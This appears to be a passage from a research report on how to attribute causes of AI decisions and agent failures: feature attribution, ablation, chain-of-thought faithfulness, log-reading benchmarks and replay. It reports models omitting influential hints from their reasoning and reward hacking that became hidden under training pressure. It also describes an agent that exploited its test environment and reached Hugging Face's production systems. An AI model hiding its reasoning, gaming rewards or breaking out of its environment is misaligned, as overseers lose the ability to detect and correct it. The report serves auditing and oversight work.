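*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk model for which SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. The paper argues that averaging the two rankings would not help, because it would produce a third ranking that neither method supports. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, as in the table above. A disagreement suggests a fault only if the methods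 use the same reference data, settings and definition of a missing feature.

The way data is recorded can also change a model's explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped people's ages into bands and kept the same type of classifier. Depending on the test, SHAP values changed substantially in 45% to 94% of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features barely changed, so a reviewer could trust the ranking more than the exact SHAP values. When Patel repeated each method on the same data, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

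### Picking a convenient explanation

When there are many defensible answers, an analyst can search for the one they want. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easy this is when the analyst can also choose the model. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard model and used SHAP to find its most important feature. They then had software search for another model that was at least as accurate but ranked that feature below the top three. The search succeeded within an hour on 15 datasets. On 14 of those it took less than six minutes, and the fastest search took three seconds.

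If two features carry much the same information, a model can rely on either one and be just as accurate, so someone can shift its SHAP values without changing its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues write that this is impossible if all the features are independent. They present no evidence that anyone has shifted SHAP values this way in practice.

After an incident, a company might explain a substitute, such as a retrained version, instead of the model that made the decision. This could happen innocently if nobody had kept the original. A substitute that makes the same decision may still rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction, across 20 datasets, and found that 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the top three features. In one example using census data, a person's sex was among the top three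 for one model but not for the other, so an auditor looking for discrimination would have flagged only one of them.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, make a broader argument against relying on these methods. Engineers debugging their own model all want the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may sue wants an explanation the customer can't contest. The bank can influence the result by choosing the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can't check these choices against the model's one true internal reason, because a complicated model generally doesn't have one.

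A plausible explanation also doesn't show that the model learned anything sensible. Bordt and colleagues trained a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations for the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

The argument applies directly to a company that explains its own losses. It is weaker against an independent investigator who has the original model and chooses the method, settings and reference data before seeing any results, because that investigator cannot pick the explanation they prefer. Even then, each row of the fraud model's table would still be a legitimate explanation, so the ambiguity remains. Bordt and colleagues recommend testing the decisions themselves, which would avoid the problem.

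### Switching off parts of the model

Ablation means removing a component of a model and measuring how the model's output changes. Researchers may set the component's output to zero or to its average, or replace it with the output it would have had for a different input. If the model then does much worse, the component seems important. If little changes, the component may still have contributed to the original output.

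McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed why that conclusion can be wrong. They gave a language model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured how much each layer supported the model's preferred next word. They measured the layer's direct effect with everything else held fixed, and its total effect by replacing the layer's output and letting later layers respond.

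In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the layer's own contribution, although one would expect it to be larger because the damage should spread. When McGrath and colleagues disabled an attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer often contributed more. Other late layers, which normally reduced support for the preferred word, reduced it less. In the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost support, so a layer that had contributed 10 points would appear to have contributed only 3.

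The late score and the trusted status mask each other in the same way in the payment rule. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part of a model is the layer that acted in the original run or the one that compensates when that layer is removed. They suggest approaching the question through Halpern's work on actual causes.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) bases a method on this problem. It removes the main group of components, then looks for previously weak ones that have become important. A reviewer could similarly find the late score and the trusted status by removing one and then testing the other.

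*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the later components that compensate for a removal always respond in proportion to what they receive, rather than lying dormant as backups until something switches them on. On this view, removing a component completely shows only one point on that scale. If this is right, the compensating components were already affecting the answer in the original run, and an investigator would be wrong to call them backups.

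Even a perfect ablation identifies only which component mattered, not which signal it carried. A reviewer who learned that layer 18 mattered would still have to show that it carried the warning about changed bank details. Ablation also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider rarely has.

### Reading the model's own reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is easier to get and to understand. It is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Studies from 2023 had already found that the steps often justify an answer the model reached in some other way, according to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026).

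To test faithfulness, researchers often plant a hint. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether the reasoning credits the hint. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) writes the measure as a fraction:

*share of influential hints credited = switches that credit the hint / all switches to the hinted answer*

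Suppose a payment model holds 500 payments. The company adds the line "a colleague has already cleared this customer" to each case, and the model now releases 100 of them. If its reasoning mentions the colleague in 30 of those 100, it acknowledged the line in 30% of the cases where its decision changed. This percentage leaves out payments the model would have released without the line, so it cannot detect cases where the line was one of several signals that were each enough for release.

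*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, applied this test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to the summary in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, the models rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them.

A low share shows that the reasoning leaves out real influences. A high share is less conclusive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) explains that the model may still omit other causes or write steps that did not affect its output. The model may also process several lines of reasoning internally and write down only one.

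Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for them on ordinary test questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is giving the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

The most encouraging recent result comes from *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), which tested eleven models. Its hints were puzzles, such as an arithmetic expression whose solution was the answer. Some models could solve a puzzle without writing anything down, while others needed to work through it in text. Even the models that didn't need to write anything down usually mentioned the hint. The paper's only explanation is a conjecture that later stages of training may reinforce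 the habit.

Nobody had told those models to conceal anything. Some models have considerable control over what they write. Cheng (2026) reports in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability.

Reviewers cannot combine these results into one rate that applies to every incident. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that the placement of a hint affects faithfulness, so a rate measured with hints in a user's question may not hold for a warning that arrives from another program. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that automated metrics fail to detect unfaithfulness where models are wrong, and those are the cases reviewers care about most.

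A reviewer with access to the model's internal activity may learn more. In the 2026 study *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to predict whether a model used a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought. After the model had finished writing, the probes did better.

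### How training can hide a shortcut

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought.

Cheng quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. A reader who relied on the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

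In a comparable run, Google removed the reasoning from view, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and contributed to no released model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

The two rates show how much a reviewer can learn when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose a model never mentions a shortcut it did not take, and the reviewer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it took one. If the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the probability falls to 0.112/1.112, or 10%, for the model at the start of training, but only to 0.364/1.364, or 27%, for the model at the end. If a model left out 80% of its shortcuts, the probability would still be 44%, so the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the lack of a mention.

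### Which sentences changed the answer

Even when a sentence in the reasoning mentions a signal, that sentence may have had no effect on the answer. In early tests, researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measures the effect of each sentence by resampling. The method cuts the reasoning off just before the sentence and has the model continue from there many times. It selects the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, then compares their final answers with those the model gives when the original sentence is present.

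*Thought Branches* (2025) gives the formula. If *p*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a* with the original sentence and *p′*(*a*) is its probability with a different one, then

*importance = sum over all answers of p′(a) × ln(p′(a)/p(a))*

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a payment model releases a payment 80% of the time when its reasoning includes "this customer is on the trusted list", and 40% of the time when it writes something else. The sentence's importance is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. If the sentence made no difference, its importance would be 0.

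*Thought Anchors* found that, in two fairly small models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters, sentences about planning or uncertainty tended to matter more than those that recalled a fact or carried out a calculation. If this also holds for larger models, reviewers may focus on the wrong sentence. After a fraud, the sentence recalling the changed bank details stands out, but the answer may have depended on an earlier, duller sentence, such as "I should check whether this customer is trusted".

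Models can also compensate for a missing sentence, much as layers do for each other. If a reviewer removes the sentence about the trusted list, the model might write the same thing two sentences later and still release the payment. The original sentence would then look unimportant. *Thought Branches* therefore adds a stricter measure, which compares the answers when the idea is absent from the whole chain of thought. An idea's resilience is the number of times the researchers must remove it before it stops reappearing.

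Both measures describe the effect of the text, but a signal can also influence an answer without passing through the text. Even if the sentence about changed bank details scores near zero, the warning may still have affected the decision. To rule that out, the reviewer would have to change the warning itself.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning is worth keeping despite its gaps. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model that reads another model's reasoning can be far better at catching reward hacking than one that sees only actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a stronger model, in this way, though both models are now old. When a payment agent sends money despite a warning, its reasoning may be the only way to tell whether it overlooked the warning or read and dismissed it.

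The reasoning also dates from before the outcome, like the examiner's original notes in the Williams case. If the company asks a model after the fraud why it released the payment, the model will write a new explanation, possibly with the fraud described in its prompt. The company should keep the original reasoning in full. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that internal reasoning may be more faithful than the visible answer.

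If a model's explanation includes specific details from the warning, such as the old and new account numbers, that is strong evidence that the model had the warning in its context, but weaker evidence that the warning changed the decision. A reviewer who reads "the bank details changed, but this customer is trusted, so release" can form the precise hypothesis that the model would have held the payment if the customer had been untrusted.

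Feature attribution can also supply hypotheses, as long as the reviewer uses the model version that made the decision and reports the method, settings and reference data. If the trusted status ranks high under every reasonable choice of these three, it is a good candidate to test first. Ablation is more useful to a developer who wants to know how the model processed the warning than to a reviewer who needs to know whether the warning mattered. None of these explanations can show by itself that the model would have held the payment if one signal had been different.

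## How well can people and AI models find the cause by reading the log?

People have long investigated failures by reading the log and deciding which step was responsible, even when a run contains a hundred steps by several components. Companies can now have a language model do this too. To measure how well models do this, researchers collect failed runs, have experts label the agent and step responsible for each failure, and compare a model's answers with those labels. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labeled agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the labeled step.

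### The first benchmark

Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. In 126 of them, software assembled a team of agents to answer one question, and these runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some have more than 100 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves, discussed every label that one of them doubted, and then checked each other's work. They spent 84 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. If an agent had failed to find a fact online, for example, the experts had to visit the same websites to see whether the fact was there.

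Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it flagged one as a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with an average of 11.6% for picking a step at random.

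The model's answers were more useful as a rough guide. When it read the whole log of a long run, its answer was within five steps of the labeled step 43% of the time. Across the long runs, all three methods also correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors. That could help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it is less useful in an incident review, which has to explain a single run.

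### Current models

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for newer models on part of Who&When. The random-guess row comes from the original benchmark and covers all 184 runs.

| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
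| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Models have improved considerably since 2025, when GPT-4o's best step accuracy was about 20% on short runs and 8% on long ones. The exact figures are much less certain because, judging by the percentages, the test sets had only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. The top step score on long runs, 39.3%, is 11 out of 28, with a 95% interval from about 24% to 58%. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on the long runs by one run.

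The 82% for naming the agent is also less impressive than it looks. All the long runs come from one system, in which the agent that browses the web makes more of the decisive errors than any other agent, so a model could do fairly well by blaming that agent every time. Naming the right agent also may not help the reviewer much, because one agent can act dozens of times in a run. In 13 of the 28 long runs, Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step.

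### What models encode but don't state

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal activity contains the right answer when its written answer is wrong. They needed access to that activity, so they used seven small open-weight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen 2.5, two of Llama 3.2 and two of Gemma 3. They recorded each model's activity at the end of every step in a log and trained a probe to recognize the responsible step from it. The probe's answer was the step it scored highest.

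On short runs, the probes found the labeled step in 37% to 48% of cases, while the best of three prompting methods on the same models found it in 11% to 24%. On long runs, the ranges were 18% to 29% for the probes and 4% to 18% for prompting. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right step more often than they output it. In a further experiment, the researchers found parts of each model that tended to focus on the responsible step and fed that information to the parts that produce the answer. This raised every model's step accuracy above its best prompting result.

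Training may also explain some of the gap. The probes had learned from labeled examples and the prompted models had not, so a probe might pick out steps that resemble the labeled ones without identifying why the run failed. Xu and Gao (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their probe of a larger Qwen model found 78% of the errors that researchers had planted in runs, but only 31% of those that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1, with no such training, found 55% of the agents' own errors.

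Zheng and colleagues also trained separate probes at two points in every layer of each model. If they chose which probe to report by its score on the test runs, the reported accuracy is too high, for the same reason that searching through many signals turns up false causes. The results don't show whether the much larger models in the table encode more information than their output contains.

### What a log of outputs leaves out

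The logs in Who&When show what each agent wrote but not everything it was given to read. Chen and colleagues examined the 184 failures and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone.

In the payment agents' run, for example, the log of outputs would include the researcher's report that the customer had confirmed the new bank details by phone, but not the fraudster's email. A reviewer could not tell whether the researcher had made up the call or repeated a lie. Making up the call would suggest a problem with the model, while repeating a lie would suggest a problem with where the researcher looked for proof.

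Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to include this information. It contains 220 failures from three systems, with the full input to every step and metadata for each run, such as the agents' instructions, tools and system design. Three experts labeled the runs. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

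Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o tools for looking up individual steps, then removed parts of the logs to measure the effect of missing information.

| What the model could read | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Restoring the inputs and metadata nearly doubled step accuracy, and the inputs mattered more than the metadata. But even with the complete record, GPT-4o named the wrong step in 70% of the runs. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might do better with the same information.

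The model also found late errors more often than early ones in the Magentic-One runs, but the other two systems showed no such pattern. In the Magentic-One runs, it found 52% of the decisive errors in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third, where most of them occurred. An early planning mistake may look reasonable until something goes wrong much later.

Removing an agent's written reasoning from the log can make the cause even harder to find than removing inputs does. Xu and Gao tested three models on 311 logs from a text game in which researchers had planted one error per run. The models found 56% to 59% of the errors with the reasoning in the log, and only 11% to 15% without it. The effect may be smaller for ordinary failures, because the planted errors often showed in the reasoning.

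Information about the outcome can also help. When Chen and colleagues withheld the correct answer to the task, average step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%. Knowing the correct answer lets a reader check which intermediate results were wrong, but it doesn't show which of those results the final answer depended on.

### Reading the log again

A reader of a long log may stop at the first plausible cause. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tested a remedy they call Continual Search. A model first opens whatever parts of the log it chooses and gives an answer. In each of three further turns, it is prompted to challenge that answer and look for evidence it hasn't read. In a control condition, it is prompted only to reconsider.

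The test used 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Each model had to classify the first consequential error and was scored from 0 to 1 (F1). Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search, which tells the model to look for new evidence, but only to 0.479 when told to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with either instruction.

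On a separate benchmark of 148 runs, Raj and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read each log four times independently and took the most common answer. This scored 0.430, compared with 0.482 for a single reading and 0.543 for Continual Search, which cost about half as much as the vote. A reviewer should therefore not treat agreement between repeated readings by the same model as confirmation.

Continual Search can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. On the short runs in Who&When, GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.516 to 0.437. The model had already read nearly everything by the end of its first turn, so the later prompts mainly pressured it to change its answer.

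Investigators of a major AI incident also had to read the record more than once. In 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and then gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Raj and colleagues, investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct the sequence, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before. An account written after the first pass might have seemed complete, but it would have lacked the evidence found later.

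### Tracing what each step used

Other methods try to reconstruct how information moved through the run. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where each problem came from and what it affected, and chooses the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed.

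In one example, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, another agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 reports that the rankings share five films, when they share six. The table from step 12 includes the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 leaves it out. Using the graph, the model traces the error to step 16 rather than to the search that supplied the data or the step that reported the wrong number.

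Deng and colleagues tested this method, DeFA, on all 184 Who&When failures with three different models. The ranges below cover those three models.

| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 15–18% | 46–47% | 61–73% |
| DeFA | 49–53% | 55–57% | 69–72% |

The strongest competing method for each model found the exact step in 39% to 44% of runs. DeFA's large advantage over plain reading nearly disappears when an answer within three steps counts as correct. Plain reading often reaches the right part of the log, and some of its near misses may come from miscounting the steps. But in a run of nine steps, three steps either way covers most of the log.

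CHIEF, a method Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, also builds a graph. It divides the task into parts, has a model write a standard for what each part should have achieved, and works backward from the parts that fell short. With the correct answer available, it found the step in 52.0% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones. But the model can see the rest of the failed run when it writes the standards, so they could reflect hindsight.

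Published scores may also not hold in other tests. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, retested CHIEF with a different model and without giving it the correct answers. Its step accuracy on the long runs was 19.0%, compared with 29.3% when the original test withheld the answers. It scored 2.3% on a new set of software tasks with runs averaging 120 steps. Chen and colleagues could not match the published results of any of the four earlier methods they tried to reproduce, none of which had runnable code available.

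### Errors that researchers planted

Labeling failures by hand is slow, so some benchmarks use runs in which researchers deliberately introduced an error. Scores on these are much higher. On one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues report 76% to 80% step accuracy for DeFA and 68% to 72% for reading the whole log.

Planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier to score each step without seeing the task or any other step, so it could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It still found the planted error in 95% of runs from one Who&When Pro system and 100% from another. In the second system, the agent's written reasoning stopped after the planted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 runs.

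Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on these runs, and both reached nearly 100% accuracy. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on these labels, lost at most 9 points. A company buying a log-reading tool should therefore ask how it performs on failures that nobody planted.

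In another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, the word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. Most of the planted errors were in different kinds of tasks from the natural ones, which may explain part of this contrast. Within one kind of task, the classifier's gap between planted and natural errors shrank from 46 points to 13, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

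### Contestable labels or weak reading?

A model can score badly because it misread the log or because the label is only one of several reasonable answers. In and colleagues attribute low scores to the labels. Their three experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, and when the researchers sampled several answers from a model, those answers matched many of the steps that different experts had chosen. They conclude that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer.

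Their argument has some support. Zhang and colleagues' experts doubted many of their own labels, and some Who&When cases can't be decided because of the missing inputs. But a reader who names more steps will also match more labels by luck. Xu and Gao give an extreme example from a benchmark that asks for every faulty agent. A rule that marks every agent as faulty scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, nearly as high as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. The rule named exactly the right set in 1.5% of cases, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

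Other results suggest that models read logs poorly. Qi and colleagues had three people label 400 failed customer-service runs and 86 failed software runs. Their agreement on which step caused the failure was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for software, on a similar scale (Fleiss' kappa). Seven models that only read the logs found the labeled step in 42% to 53% of the customer-service runs and 7% to 17% of the software runs. At least two of the three people chose the same step in 98% of the customer-service runs, so disputed labels can't explain much of the models' shortfall there. They may explain more of it in software.

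DeFA's results on Who&When support the same conclusion. With the same models and labels, DeFA found about three times as many of the labeled steps as plain reading did, so the labels don't explain why plain reading scored below 20%. The labels could still limit how much higher scores can go. A perfect reader that missed the 21% of cases Chen and colleagues consider undecidable but matched every other label would score 79%, well above DeFA's 49% to 53%.

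Finding the cause by reading the log is hard partly because failed runs contain many real mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and counted 381, or 7.6 per run. Only one error in each run was decisive. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 62%, and 7% were never repaired but affected nothing afterward. The remaining 31% persisted to the end of the run. A mistake that a reviewer finds in the log may therefore not be the decisive one, even if it is real and still visible in the result.

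Qi and colleagues' method, TrajDebug, requires the model to quote the mistaken statement and the instruction or earlier evidence that it contradicts. It then checks whether the agent later corrected the mistake and whether the mistake affected the result. With the same underlying model, this raised step accuracy from 43% to 53% on the customer-service runs and from 17% to 24% on the software runs. A human reviewer could apply the same checks to a suspected cause.

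Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how the diagnosis will be used. Qi and colleagues gave an agent a diagnosis of each failed run and let it try again. Its average success rate rose from 78% to 89% with TrajDebug's diagnoses, and to 87% with diagnoses from a model that had only read the log. The rougher diagnoses helped the agent nearly as much, but a report that assigns responsibility for a loss must identify the right step.

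## Can re-running the decision settle the question?

A reviewer who blames one signal is claiming that the run would have gone differently without it. An executed counterfactual tests that claim by changing one thing in the recorded run and running the system from that point. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, treats past failures and statistical associations as evidence that a cause is plausible, while a controlled re-run examines the effect of the suspected cause itself.

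Take the payment agents whose researcher believed a fraudster's email about a phone call. To test whether the email led to the release, the company would follow these steps:

1. Restore everything as it was just before the researcher read the email, including the messages so far, the files and the state of every tool.
2. Replace the email with one that mentions no call.
3. Let the agents continue to the end, and repeat this many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.
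4. Do the same with the original email in place.
5. Compare how often the agents release the payment with each email.

Without the runs that keep the original email, the company would credit its change with every hold, including those that would have happened anyway.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, the method Shah uses to find the last step that could still rescue a run, allows five kinds of change.

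| Change | Example in the payment agents' run |
|---|---|
| Have the same model decide a step again | The researcher reads the same email and writes a new report |
| Force a particular action | The researcher reports that there is no record of a call |
| Replace what a tool returned | The search finds no email from the fraudster |
| Edit the history the agent sees | The planner's instruction to search the emails disappears |
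| Switch to another model from that step on | A newer model takes over as researcher |

Re-running the decision shows how much the outcome depended on chance at that step, but not which signal the model relied on. If the researcher accepted the email in all 100 repeats, its step would appear to make no difference, even if removing the email would have led to a hold every time. To test a signal, the reviewer has to change what the tool returned or what the agent saw.

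Early steps can look more important than they were, because a restart also repeats every later step. Restarting from the planner's step 100 times produced 71 holds, but about 60 would have occurred even if the planner's instruction had no effect, since restarts from the researcher's step produced 60. Only the 11 extra holds are evidence against the planner, and they could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 24 percentage points.

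Shah reports an interval with every result. For the share of runs with a bad outcome, Shah uses a Wilson interval, which remains usable when there are few runs or the share is near 0% or 100%. The interval is 50% to 69% for 60 holds in 100 runs, and 23% to 88% for 3 holds in 5 runs. For the change from the original outcome, Shah uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results to see how much the difference varies.

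Testing one step at a time also gives misleading totals when a failure requires two steps to go wrong. Shah simulated such a run, with a third step that had no effect on the outcome. Each of the two steps that matter goes wrong 30% of the time when decided again, so a fresh run fails 9% of the time, and the original choices account for the other 91 percentage points. Restarting from the earlier step removes all 91, because the later step is decided again too. Restarting from the later step removes 70. The two effects add up to 161 points, although there are only 91 to explain.

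Shapley values divide the 91 points without double counting. Fixing one step at its original error raises the failure rate by 21 points (from 9% to 30%) if the other step is free to vary, and by 70 points (from 30% to 100%) if the other step is already fixed at its error. The average is 45.5 points, so each step should get 0.455. Shah's method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, for a total of 0.909, compared with the exact 0.91.

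The method has passed only this test and one other, a simulated three-step run with a single decisive step. Both tests used small artificial models with known answers, so they show that the calculation works but not how accurate it is for real agents.

### A repair or a lucky second try?

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often a failure recurs when nobody changes anything. They re-ran 536 failed runs from three agent systems with the model's temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. When they ran the whole task again, the same failure occurred 68% of the time, but in all three attempts for only 41% of cases.

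A tool called SymTrace records every model response and tool result. During a replay, it returns the recorded responses up to a chosen point and stops if a request doesn't match the record. Using it raised the two figures to 81% and 52%. A reviewer who changes one thing, runs the system once and sees the failure disappear has therefore learned little. The new run may not have succeeded either, because re-running the whole task produced a correct result within three attempts in at most 6.9% of cases.

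Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure the effect of a change against a placebo. They collected 62 failures by AI agents in a simulated back office of an online retailer. For each failure, a model that had read the log chose one action to replace. They restored the run to that point, checked that every earlier tool result matched the record exactly, and let the agent continue five times with the replacement. As the placebo, they also continued the run five times with the original action, and they subtracted that success rate from the replacement's.

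Replacement actions chosen by Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). When failed runs were restarted with their original action, 28% succeeded from a random step, but only 3.5% of the same failures succeeded from just before their first irreversible action. So the placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action, has to start at the same step as the rerun with the changed action.

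In one of these failures, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. The models proposed different repairs:

| Replacement | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Issue a different refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

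Two changes nine steps apart each seemed to help. Canale and Soulis point out that a change that fixes a run does not necessarily correct the earliest cause of the failure. Changing the refund seemed to make things worse, but five runs are too few to be sure.

The researchers also excluded runs whose outcomes varied too much when restarted, and kept 103 of 143. An incident reviewer can't set an incident aside because its outcome varies on replay. *Before the Fall*, which used replay to find where tool-using agents began to fail, classified 7 of 25 natural failures and 23 of 50 failures with planted faults as unstable. It recommends reporting that uncertainty instead of assigning every failure a root cause.

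### Does it improve on reading the log?

Chen and colleagues had a model check its proposed explanations of the TraceElephant failures by re-running the system from the suspected steps. Average step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more correct answers in 220 runs, and agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, each test continued for only three steps after the change, so it might not reach the final outcome. This may explain the small gain. Some labels also depend on what a component was supposed to do, which a re-run cannot show.

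In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judged their method by whether its changes worked instead of comparing its answers with labels. A model reads the log, suggests what went wrong and edits an instruction or plan at that point. The system then runs three times from the edit. Ma and colleagues call a suggestion validated if at least two runs succeed, and refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no extra progress.

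| Tasks | Suggestions tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

Overall, 18% to 28% of the edited runs succeeded on these tasks, and 49% succeeded on a set of math problems. The refuted suggestions may be more useful to a reviewer. In one case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a data file. The agent had already opened the file in the original run, and when it was told to open the file, it did so and the run still failed.

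Inconclusive results were common because the agents often did not carry out the edit. One was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so. Some of the validated results could be due to luck, because the rule does not compare them with unedited runs. If unedited runs succeeded 28% of the time, as in Canale and Soulis's random restarts, at least two out of three would succeed 19% of the time by chance. The real rate for these harder tasks may be much lower.

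*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a re-run to revise the original diagnosis. On four benchmarks, its method located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model to examine the log. This is better evidence that re-running helps find a cause as well as a repair.

Some methods that sound like re-running the decision often don't run the system. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) report repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failures by replacing one step. They executed the repaired runs only for programming tasks, where the rate was 41%. For the other three kinds of task, a model predicted what would have happened, so those results are another interpretation of the log.

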